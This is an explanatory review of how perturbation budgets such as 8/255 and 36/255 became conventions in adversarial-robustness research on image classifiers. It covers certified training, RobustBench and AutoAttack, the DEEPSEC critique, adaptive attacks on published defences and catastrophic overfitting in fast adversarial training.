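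De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared accuracy under attack with certified accuracy for networks with ordinary adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255 had 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. For a network trained at 8/255, the figures were 41.6% and 0%. These networks may well be as robust as their AutoAttack accuracy suggests, but current verifiers can't prove it.

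Researchers train networks specifically to make robustness proofs succeed, usually by including the computed bounds in the training loss. The bounds widen as the budget grows, and keeping them tight lowers the network's accuracy more. This gives researchers who study certified robustness a practical reason to report results at small budgets.

### 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10

The effect was severe in early work. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) tested each dataset at a small budget and at the usual attack budget. The 0.1 budget on MNIST came from an earlier paper by Wong and Kolter, and others had reported a certified result at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the best single network at each budget.

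| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 85.1% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 28.7% | 21.8% |

At 8/255, the network misclassified more than 70% of ordinary photographs, so comparing methods at that budget would have shown little about which could produce a usable classifier. At 2/255, the networks were at least moderately accurate and had visible room for improvement.

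The small budgets have since become conventions too. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images. The stated reason is to align with recent literature. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares its own runs of older methods with the published figures at 2/255 and 8/255.

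Progress since 2018 has differed greatly between the two CIFAR-10 budgets. The 2021 row below is for an IBP-trained network listed in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021).

| Year and network | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Wong and colleagues | 68.3% | 53.9% | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| 2021, IBP training | – | – | 48.9% | 35.0% |
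| 2026, De Palma | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |

De Palma's results are the best so far for ReLU networks. The certified accuracy of these networks at 8/255 has barely changed in five years, although their clean accuracy has improved by about 6 percentage points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this budget, where networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and special kinds of unit do better.

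At 8/255, De Palma's network had an accuracy of 36.4% under AutoAttack, only 1.3 points above its certified accuracy. At 2/255 the gap was 6.2 points. The problem at the larger budget is the clean accuracy lost in making the network provable. Its clean accuracy was 55%, while a network of the same design with ordinary adversarial training reached 78%.

Both certified figures are far below the 75.28% robust accuracy of the best network on RobustBench at 8/255. Part of the difference comes from network size, since De Palma used a seven-layer network, and part comes from the accuracy lost in making proofs possible.

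Larger photographs are even harder to certify. At 1/255, half the smallest CIFAR-10 budget, De Palma's certified accuracy was 27.6% on TinyImageNet and 14.1% on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

### Where 36/255 came from

Wong and colleagues also trained networks against L2 perturbations. They converted their L-infinity budgets to L2, aiming for a ball with roughly the same volume as the L-infinity cube. This changed the budget from 0.1 to 1.58 on MNIST and from 2/255 to 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

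Both numbers fit the approximation r = ε√(d/π). For MNIST, with d = 784, it gives 1.58, somewhat higher than the 1.36 from the exact volume formula. For CIFAR-10, it gives 36/255 only if d is the number of pixels, 1,024. But the attacker can change each pixel's three colour values separately, so d should be 3,072, which gives 62.5/255.

The 36/255 budget appears to be too small for its stated purpose because someone counted pixels instead of values. By the exact formula, it matches an L-infinity budget of about 1.3 levels, not 2.

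The 36/255 budget nevertheless became standard for networks built around a Lipschitz constant. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10, and applies 36/255 unchanged to TinyImageNet. Repeating the original calculation with TinyImageNet's larger pixel count would have doubled the budget to 72/255.

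*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent results of this type. On CIFAR-10 it used L2 budgets of 36/255 and its multiples 72/255 and 108/255. Its largest network, also trained on synthetic images, had a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three budgets. Even 108/255, about 0.42, is below the L2 budget of 0.5 that is usual for attacks.

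A budget of 36/255 has also been used on ImageNet, where it amounts to less than a tenth of a level per value when spread evenly. A network with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at that budget.

Certificates of this kind can be wrong if the software that computes them is unreliable. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common source of error is a numerical method that approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. If it stops early, its estimate of the constant is too small and the certified distance is too large.

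### The distances used in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't need a known Lipschitz constant for the original network. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and outputs the class with the most votes. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common classes, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the prediction can't change within an L2 distance of

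R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.25, the winning class gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up 1%. Then R is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the program estimates p_A and p_B from a limited number of votes.

The method produces a separate distance for every image, so researchers can simply count how many images exceed any given value. They usually report several round values and not one fixed budget. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) used steps of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet, choosing the best network at each distance:

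| L2 distance | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | – |
| 0.5 | 46% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 11% | 21% |

ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, yet its figures are higher from 0.5 onwards, probably because its images are larger. A change of length 1.0, spread evenly, shifts each value by 4.6 levels on CIFAR-10 but only 0.7 on ImageNet, which also makes the wider steps on ImageNet reasonable. Recent work uses similar values. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and 1.0 and 2.0 on ImageNet.

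The researcher still has to choose the noise level, which favours some distances over others. More noise allows larger certified distances but makes the images harder to recognise. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), doubling the noise level σ from 0.25 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy at a distance of 2.0 from 8.5% to 12.5%, but left it unchanged at 44.3% at a distance of 0.75.

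Hu and colleagues describe 36/255 as the usual L2 distance for certified ImageNet results with Lipschitz-based methods and 1 as the usual distance with smoothing, a sevenfold difference. A separate network they trained for a distance of 1 reached a certified accuracy of 22.4%, 8 points above the previous best Lipschitz-based result. Smoothing had already reached 39% at that distance in 2020, but its guarantee is probabilistic and requires many runs of the network per image, whereas a Lipschitz-based certificate needs one.

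## How did RobustBench fix the values, and what has it recorded?

By 2020 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which of the proposed defences worked. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to test them in the same way. Each leaderboard covers one dataset, one norm and one budget, so researchers who wanted a place on it had to defend against exactly that budget. The best CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 rose from 44% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues to about 75% in 2025, mostly because researchers trained larger networks on far more images.

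### One budget for each leaderboard

Croce and colleagues set the L-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, whatever the image resolution. They set the L2 budget at 0.5 for both CIFAR datasets. In July 2026 Bunzel counted 186 defended models on four leaderboards: 98 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 at L2 0.5, 38 for CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 30 for ImageNet at 4/255. CIFAR-100 had no L2 leaderboard.

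Croce and colleagues wrote that researchers had chosen these thresholds in earlier papers so that no permitted change would alter the true class. The history of 8/255 and 4/255 doesn't really support this claim.

The budgets had the practical advantage of matching those used to train existing networks. Critics had faulted an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing networks under threat models they had not been trained for, and for using excessively large perturbations. To avoid both faults, Croce and colleagues matched each RobustBench leaderboard's threat model to the one used in training. Most CIFAR-10 defences had been trained at 8/255, so it was the natural test budget. That choice then gave researchers a reason to train new defences at 8/255 too.

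The software that comes with the leaderboard uses a default budget. In the paper's example, a user tests a network by typing the names of the dataset and the norm, with no value for ε.

### How AutoAttack tests a network

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to turn into adversarial examples.

- The opening attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It raises the cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on.
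- Next comes the same version of PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This takes the gap between the scores of the true class and the best wrong class, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the ratio, but it can make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a chosen wrong class.
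- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help.

In a demonstration, Croce and colleagues run the two PGD attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which the network classifies correctly without an attack. The cross-entropy attack fools it on 19 of those and the ratio attack on one more, leaving 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack had left 58%. The full AutoAttack leaves this network 59.53% accurate on the whole test set, so the 50 images must have been harder than average.

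AutoAttack needs a fixed ε because three of its four attacks search within a given budget and show only whether they succeeded, so a run at 8/255 doesn't give the accuracy at 6/255 or 10/255. The fourth, FAB, measures the size of the change needed to fool the model. A ranking also needs a common budget. If one team reported 60% accuracy at 8/255 and another reported 70% at 6/255, the figures alone wouldn't show which defence was better.

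When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they used it to re-evaluate more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. The drop was moderate for defences that worked. For example, *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), by Rice, Wong and Kolter, reported 58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack gives 53.42%. Other defences failed almost completely. RobustBench lists four from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, compared with 0.0% for an undefended network.

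AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outside evaluations, and the leaderboard ranks each defence by the lowest accuracy that any of them has found. These are three of the largest or most important corrections on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE, 2021 | 71.28% | 64.20% |
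| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust model is the uncorrected score of MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. The network in this case came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and scores 73.71% without the added operation. MeanSparse seemed to raise this by about 1.6 points until an attack with approximate gradients, the technique that broke thermometer encoding, lowered the score to 73.10%. The same thing happened to the other two MeanSparse entries on the CIFAR leaderboards at 8/255, and each scores below its original network under the best known attack.

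Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if another attack without adjustable settings consistently did better with a similar amount of computation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

### The defences that cannot enter

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence because AutoAttack can't test them reliably. The first has zero gradients, as a classifier that rounds its inputs does. The second makes random choices while processing an image, so it can give the same image different labels, and even the definition of robust accuracy has to change. The third solves an optimisation problem for each image before labelling it, as the ABS classifier for MNIST does. Computing a gradient through that optimisation is very difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation.

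Croce and colleagues argued that these features usually make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They restricted the leaderboard to defences they could test reliably, but warned that this could bias it. They promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests became available.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, observe that the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training. One of the main alternatives is adversarial purification, which uses an image generator to remove the attacker's changes before classification. It generally depends on random noise, which RobustBench doesn't allow. This rule may not keep out many strong defences, though. Huang and colleagues point out that attacks designed for purification have exposed its weaknesses. They also tested a classifier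 that relied on random noise in a similar way, and its robust accuracy fell substantially once the attack averaged over the noise.

RobustBench accepts certified networks that meet its rules. It includes a five-layer network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack gives 32.64%, so the network's true robust accuracy lies within that 0.4-point range. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

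### A note for a tenth of a level

In April 2026, seven of the 98 CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench, including TRADES, had a note that they used 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. Three CIFAR-100 entries had the same note.

The note doesn't specify whether 0.031 was the training budget or the test budget, but it was probably both. TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08% on the leaderboard, almost exactly the 53.07% that Gowal and colleagues found in 2019 when they attacked it at 0.031.

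In experiments by Huang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 78.58% at 2/255 to 55.27% at 8/255, or about 3.9 points per level of 1/255. At that rate, a tenth of a level changes the score by about 0.4 points. That is more than the 0.24-point gap between TRADES and the network just below it, by Qin and colleagues, which has no such note.

### The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255

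Several methods raised the record. TRADES added a term to the training loss to penalise the network when an attack changes its output. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) added training photographs from outside CIFAR-10. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020) combined extra photographs with a much larger network. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) then improved how training images are cropped and mixed.

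That record lasted until 2023, when Wang and colleagues published *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They trained on 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. *Robust Principles* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) gained a little more by changing the network's design. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images.

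*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual network with a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. The table gives the main steps. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the numbers give the network's depth and its width relative to a basic design.

| Year | Work | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
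|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
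| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2025 result appears to be the highest published so far, but it was not on the leaderboard in April 2026, and the 2024 network was still first there. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% in 2026 with a smaller vision transformer trained to match the internal signals of a diffusion model.

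Extra training images account for much of the progress. The 2020 network of Gowal and colleagues scores 65.87% with additional photographs, while a network of the same design scores 57.14% without them. Network size mattered less, since their smaller WideResNet-28-10 scores 62.76% with the photographs. Wu and colleagues found a larger effect from extra data. Under a PGD attack, their smaller transformer had 56.85% accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 alone and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were synthetic.

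Without extra training images, progress has been slow since 2019. WideResNet-34-10, the design behind the Mądry and TRADES results, reaches at most 58.04% on RobustBench when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, in an entry from 2022. In 2026, Huang and colleagues' method reached 57.71% with the same design.

The leaderboard's column for extra data doesn't count synthetic images, so Bartoldson and colleagues' network is listed as using no extra data even though it trained on 300 million of them. The usual justification is that the image generator was itself trained only on CIFAR-10. Readers comparing training methods need to check the notes as well as that column.

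Clean accuracy has mostly risen along with robust accuracy. TRADES is the only step in the table that lowered clean accuracy, by about 2 points. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best of which reaches 99.50% according to Bunzel.

### The L2 and ImageNet records

The table shows the best score from each year with a new record. The figures up to 2023 come from the list of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. This list leaves out a few leaderboard entries. The 2025 figure is from Wu and colleagues.

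| Year | CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 69.24% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | 80.53% | 38.14% |
| 2021 | 82.32% | – |
| 2022 | – | 47.60% |
| 2023 | 84.97% | 59.68% |
| 2025 | 86.06% | – |

The L2 records since 2020 come from the same groups and largely the same methods as those at 8/255. On ImageNet, newer network designs played a larger part. A ResNet-50 from 2020 scores 34.96%, while a newer network of roughly the same size, the ConvNeXt-T of Singh and colleagues, scores 49.46%. Synthetic images help there too. Huang and colleagues raised a larger ConvNeXt's score from 49.40% to 54.34% by adding four million of them.

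The top two ImageNet scores, 59.68% and 59.56%, are too close to rank with confidence. The software's example for ImageNet uses 5,000 test images. On a sample of that size, the gap is six images, and chance alone can easily shift such a score by 0.7 points.

Smaller samples are even less reliable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.3% on 1,000 images for a Swin-L network obtained through RobustBench. The leaderboard software lists the same network at 59.56%.

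### Can a network reach 100% at 8/255?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked why adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 remained unsolved when ordinary networks classify the dataset almost perfectly. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. The images came from seven generator settings of varying quality. They observed 233 combinations of network and dataset.

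They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict how the loss changes with the size of the network and the dataset. The main one has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they become. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, and better images lower the final loss.

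The formula implied that the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of images it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record of 73.71% came from a larger network and more computation.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that getting close to that limit with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record network had needed a little over 10^21 operations.

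This is a very long extrapolation from one family of networks, and a vision transformer might follow a different curve. The team therefore looked for another explanation of the limit and examined the images.

Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the altered versions of those images, then the originals. Their accuracy on the altered images averaged about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit in the scaling law.

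The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four viewers gave the original label, or if one viewer gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. Many had become ambiguous. But in 39% of the invalid images, most of the viewers made the same mistake as the network. For instance, the attack had turned a horse into something that looked like another animal.

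The often-quoted 10% is the average error of the human viewers, and the share of images that lost their original class is somewhat smaller. Judging by the figures for the original images, roughly 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of human error would have occurred without the attack. The network's clean accuracy implies that it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images before anyone altered them, and some of these are probably hard for people too.

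The study is small, and the viewers knew its purpose. But it tests the condition that Croce and colleagues attached to their budgets, and at 8/255 the condition seems to fail for a noticeable minority of CIFAR-10 images. The study also shows that looking at a few altered pictures can mislead, because most attacked images keep their class at this budget. The exceptions are easier to find by attacking a very robust network, which forces the attacker to make more meaningful changes.

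A score of 73.71% is therefore better than it looks, because it is about 16 points below the 90% limit rather than 26 points below 100%. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues suggested removing such images from the benchmark, but a fixed list would be hard to maintain because attacks on a different network would make different images invalid.

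The 90% figure also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attacks targeted the network. An attacker who could target human vision directly might fool people on more images, so the real limit could be lower than 90%.

High robust accuracy also doesn't mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network in a pair agreed with people about half the time, but this is weak evidence because exactly one of the two had to match each choice. In a fairer comparison, 17 RobustBench models that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

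If a future network scored well above 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the result would need careful checking. The network might have kept the original label for perturbed images that people would put in a different class, or the attacks might have missed adversarial examples.

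## How did a fixed budget decide which defences counted as progress?

A shared budget made it much easier to show that a defence didn't work, because attackers knew how large a perturbation they were allowed and could compare their results with published figures. It also led researchers to favour methods that do well at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, some of which fail at slightly larger budgets or on other kinds of image.

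### DEEPSEC and its oversized budgets

DEEPSEC was a platform for comparing attacks and defences, presented at a leading computer security conference in 2019. The project's download page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences. Its developers tested CIFAR-10 networks at L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, or about 25/255 and 51/255. Some of their other tests used 0.5 and 0.6.

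*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) objected that a budget is supposed to guarantee that an image's true class can't change. DEEPSEC's CIFAR-10 budgets were about three and six times the usual 8/255. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image grey. With 0.6, the attacker can set each pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever its original value, which is enough to draw a faint copy of a different picture.

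The objection is strongest for the budgets of 0.5 and 0.6, which simple arithmetic rules out. The CIFAR-10 budgets are also hard to defend, since 0.2 is almost the distance between the closest training images of different classes.

In DEEPSEC's favour, the literature had no uniform budget at the time. Defences published at major conferences between 2018 and 2020 reported CIFAR-10 results at 0.01, 0.02, 25/255 and 0.1, as well as at 8/255. This variety was some reason for a platform meant to cover the field to test several values, but it doesn't justify values at which the perturbation can erase the picture.

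DEEPSEC had worse faults than its budgets. Its developers described their test as white-box, but they generated the adversarial examples on an undefended network and replayed them against each defence, which is a weak transfer attack. In one of their MNIST results, attacks succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with one of 0.2. A competent attack can't do worse with a larger budget, because it can still make the smaller change.

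They also averaged results across norms. Carlini explained that a robustness of 60% meant that an attacker who picked the L-infinity norm half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5% of the time, and then picked an attack at random, would fail 60% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. On CIFAR-10, an older form of adversarial training had a better average than the method of Mądry and colleagues, although the older form had proved weaker under direct attack.

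The conventional budgets helped expose some of these errors. On MNIST at 0.3, DEEPSEC reported that PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time against an undefended network, while earlier work had reported 100% at the same budget. DEEPSEC's version of FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's reached 66% on the same network. Probably very few published figures could have served as a similar check on the CIFAR-10 results at 0.2.

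### Claims that an attacker can test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives general advice for testing defences. Its authors included Mądry, Goodfellow and Kurakin, whose earlier papers had introduced or spread several of the conventional budgets. They argued that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivial to refute, because a critic can always make a larger change.

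Attackers have to respect the stated budget too. If a defence claims to resist L2 changes up to 1.5, an adversarial example in another norm may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that a suitable norm and budget depend on the task. They didn't recommend 8/255 or any other value, and in their checklist they asked researchers to justify the bound they chose. They called the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited", but thought that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

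In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from three major machine-learning conferences, each under the threat model for which its designers had claimed robustness. They tested nine on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or 0.031. Nearly all of the original papers had included attacks designed for the specific defence, a clear improvement on earlier practice, but all thirteen defences were weaker than claimed.

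The table gives six of the CIFAR-10 results, all in the L-infinity norm.

| Defence | How it works | Budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | combines many classifiers, each giving one digit of a code | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | blends the image with others before classifying it | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
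| ME-Net | deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical training | trains a separate detector for each class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |
| Ensemble diversity | trains several networks to disagree in their errors | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |

The first, third and fourth of these networks had also been adversarially trained, so their scores could also be compared with those of adversarial training alone at the same budget. The network that used mixup inference scored 42.5% without it, so the defence had added almost nothing. ME-Net scored 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training alone achieves with the same network design. k-winners-take-all removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training provides.

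These comparisons would have been much harder if each team had chosen its own budget. For example, the ensemble trained for diversity had a reported accuracy of 30.4% at a budget of 0.02, against 27.8% for a strong adversarially trained network. A reader used to results at 8/255 would have had little idea whether either number was plausible. Tramèr and colleagues found the ensemble's lead suspicious. At a budget of 0.01, tripling the attack's step size reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, more steps and repeated attempts reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

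A claim at an unusual budget can still be refuted if it includes a number. EMPIR, which combines networks that compute at different levels of numerical precision, reportedly had 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Any image that is classified correctly under every change up to 0.1 is also classified correctly under every change up to 0.031, so accuracy at 0.031 should have been at least 13.5%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 1.5%.

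Implausible claims are easier to miss when there is no customary budget. One of the thirteen papers reported more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels by any amount. Earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels in this way is enough to make people read a different digit. A direct attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the defended network, about the same as for an undefended network.

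Large budgets are legitimately useful for finding faulty tests. The defence based on error-correcting codes had shown almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image solid grey. Its inventors took the falling accuracy as evidence that the defence was sound, but Tramèr and colleagues saw the result as a sign that the attack was failing, and traced the failure to numerically unstable calculations. Results at such budgets can only show whether an attack works, so DEEPSEC was wrong to include them in a robustness score.

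The same warning sign appeared again years later. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence with mathematically impossible claims that was accepted at the same conference as DEEPSEC. Its reported results included about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line reduced the accuracy to 0%.

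Attackers also make such mistakes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines an attack that had apparently broken a defence at 8/255. A coding error allowed changes of up to 160/255, which is twenty times the limit and more than enough to grey out an image. With the limit enforced, the defence kept some robustness. Because both sides had accepted 8/255, anyone could check whether the attack had stayed within the limit by measuring the altered images.

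### Networks that fit one budget

The disadvantages of a fixed budget begin in training, where a network can learn to resist perturbations of one size without becoming robust in general. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3 on ImageNet using single-step attacks and found that if they kept ε fixed, the network became robust only to that value.

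They therefore drew a new ε for every training image, between 0 and 16 levels, with small values more likely than large ones. The table shows the resulting accuracy. Both attacks push the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, one in a single step and the other in many.

| Training | Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
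| Ordinary | one step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Adversarial, random ε | one step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial, random ε | many steps | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Varying ε solved the problem they had noticed, since accuracy under the one-step attack was almost the same at every budget. But the network had still overfitted to that type of attack. Against an attack that took many small steps, its accuracy was hardly better than that of an ordinary network, which scored 1.8% at ε = 8.

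A few months later, Mądry and colleagues went back to a fixed ε and trained against many-step PGD. On MNIST, their network's accuracy fell sharply just above the training budget. The effect is much milder on CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues tested a network trained with ten-step PGD and measured an accuracy of 70.5% at 3/255, 45.9% at 9/255, 30.3% at 13/255 and 17.0% at 17/255, a steady loss of about 4 points per 1/255 with no sudden drop after 8/255.

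### Catastrophic overfitting in fast training

Training with ten-step PGD takes eleven gradient computations per batch, while single-step training takes two. Wong, Rice and Kolter got single-step training to work in 2020, and a line of research called fast adversarial training followed. Much of it tries to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses.

The collapse develops in roughly this way:

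- FGSM always moves the image by the same distance, so the network sees altered images only at that distance from the originals.
- The network learns to give the right answer there, without learning to do so at smaller distances.
- The loss along the attack direction then rises at first and falls again before the full step is complete. The training images can even become easier than the clean ones.
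- Training on these easy images distorts the loss further. Within a few passes through the data, and often within one, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero.

Accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time, so someone who measures only that would think training was going well. One network in this state scored 91.3% under FGSM at 5/255, higher than such networks typically score on clean images, but 0.04% under PGD at the same budget. Teymourian and colleagues call the underlying problem epsilon overfitting. They found that training with a larger budget moves the peak in FGSM accuracy to larger perturbations, as one would expect if the network is fitting the budget used in training.

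Most remedies make the perturbations more varied. N-FGSM adds strong random noise before the step. ATAS, the method from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, sets the step size separately for each image. MultiGrad looks at several gradients around an image. SORA, proposed by Teymourian and colleagues, compares the gradient before the step with the gradient after it. If the two agree, the loss is nearly a straight slope and a long step is safe. If they disagree, the loss is curved and a long step may overshoot. The maximum step is

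α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) ),

where v is a running average that measures the agreement, and is close to 1 when the slope is straight. The method then draws the step for each pixel value at random between 0 and α*. At 8/255, the upper limit of 2ε applies whenever v is above about 0.68, and the average step is then exactly 8/255.

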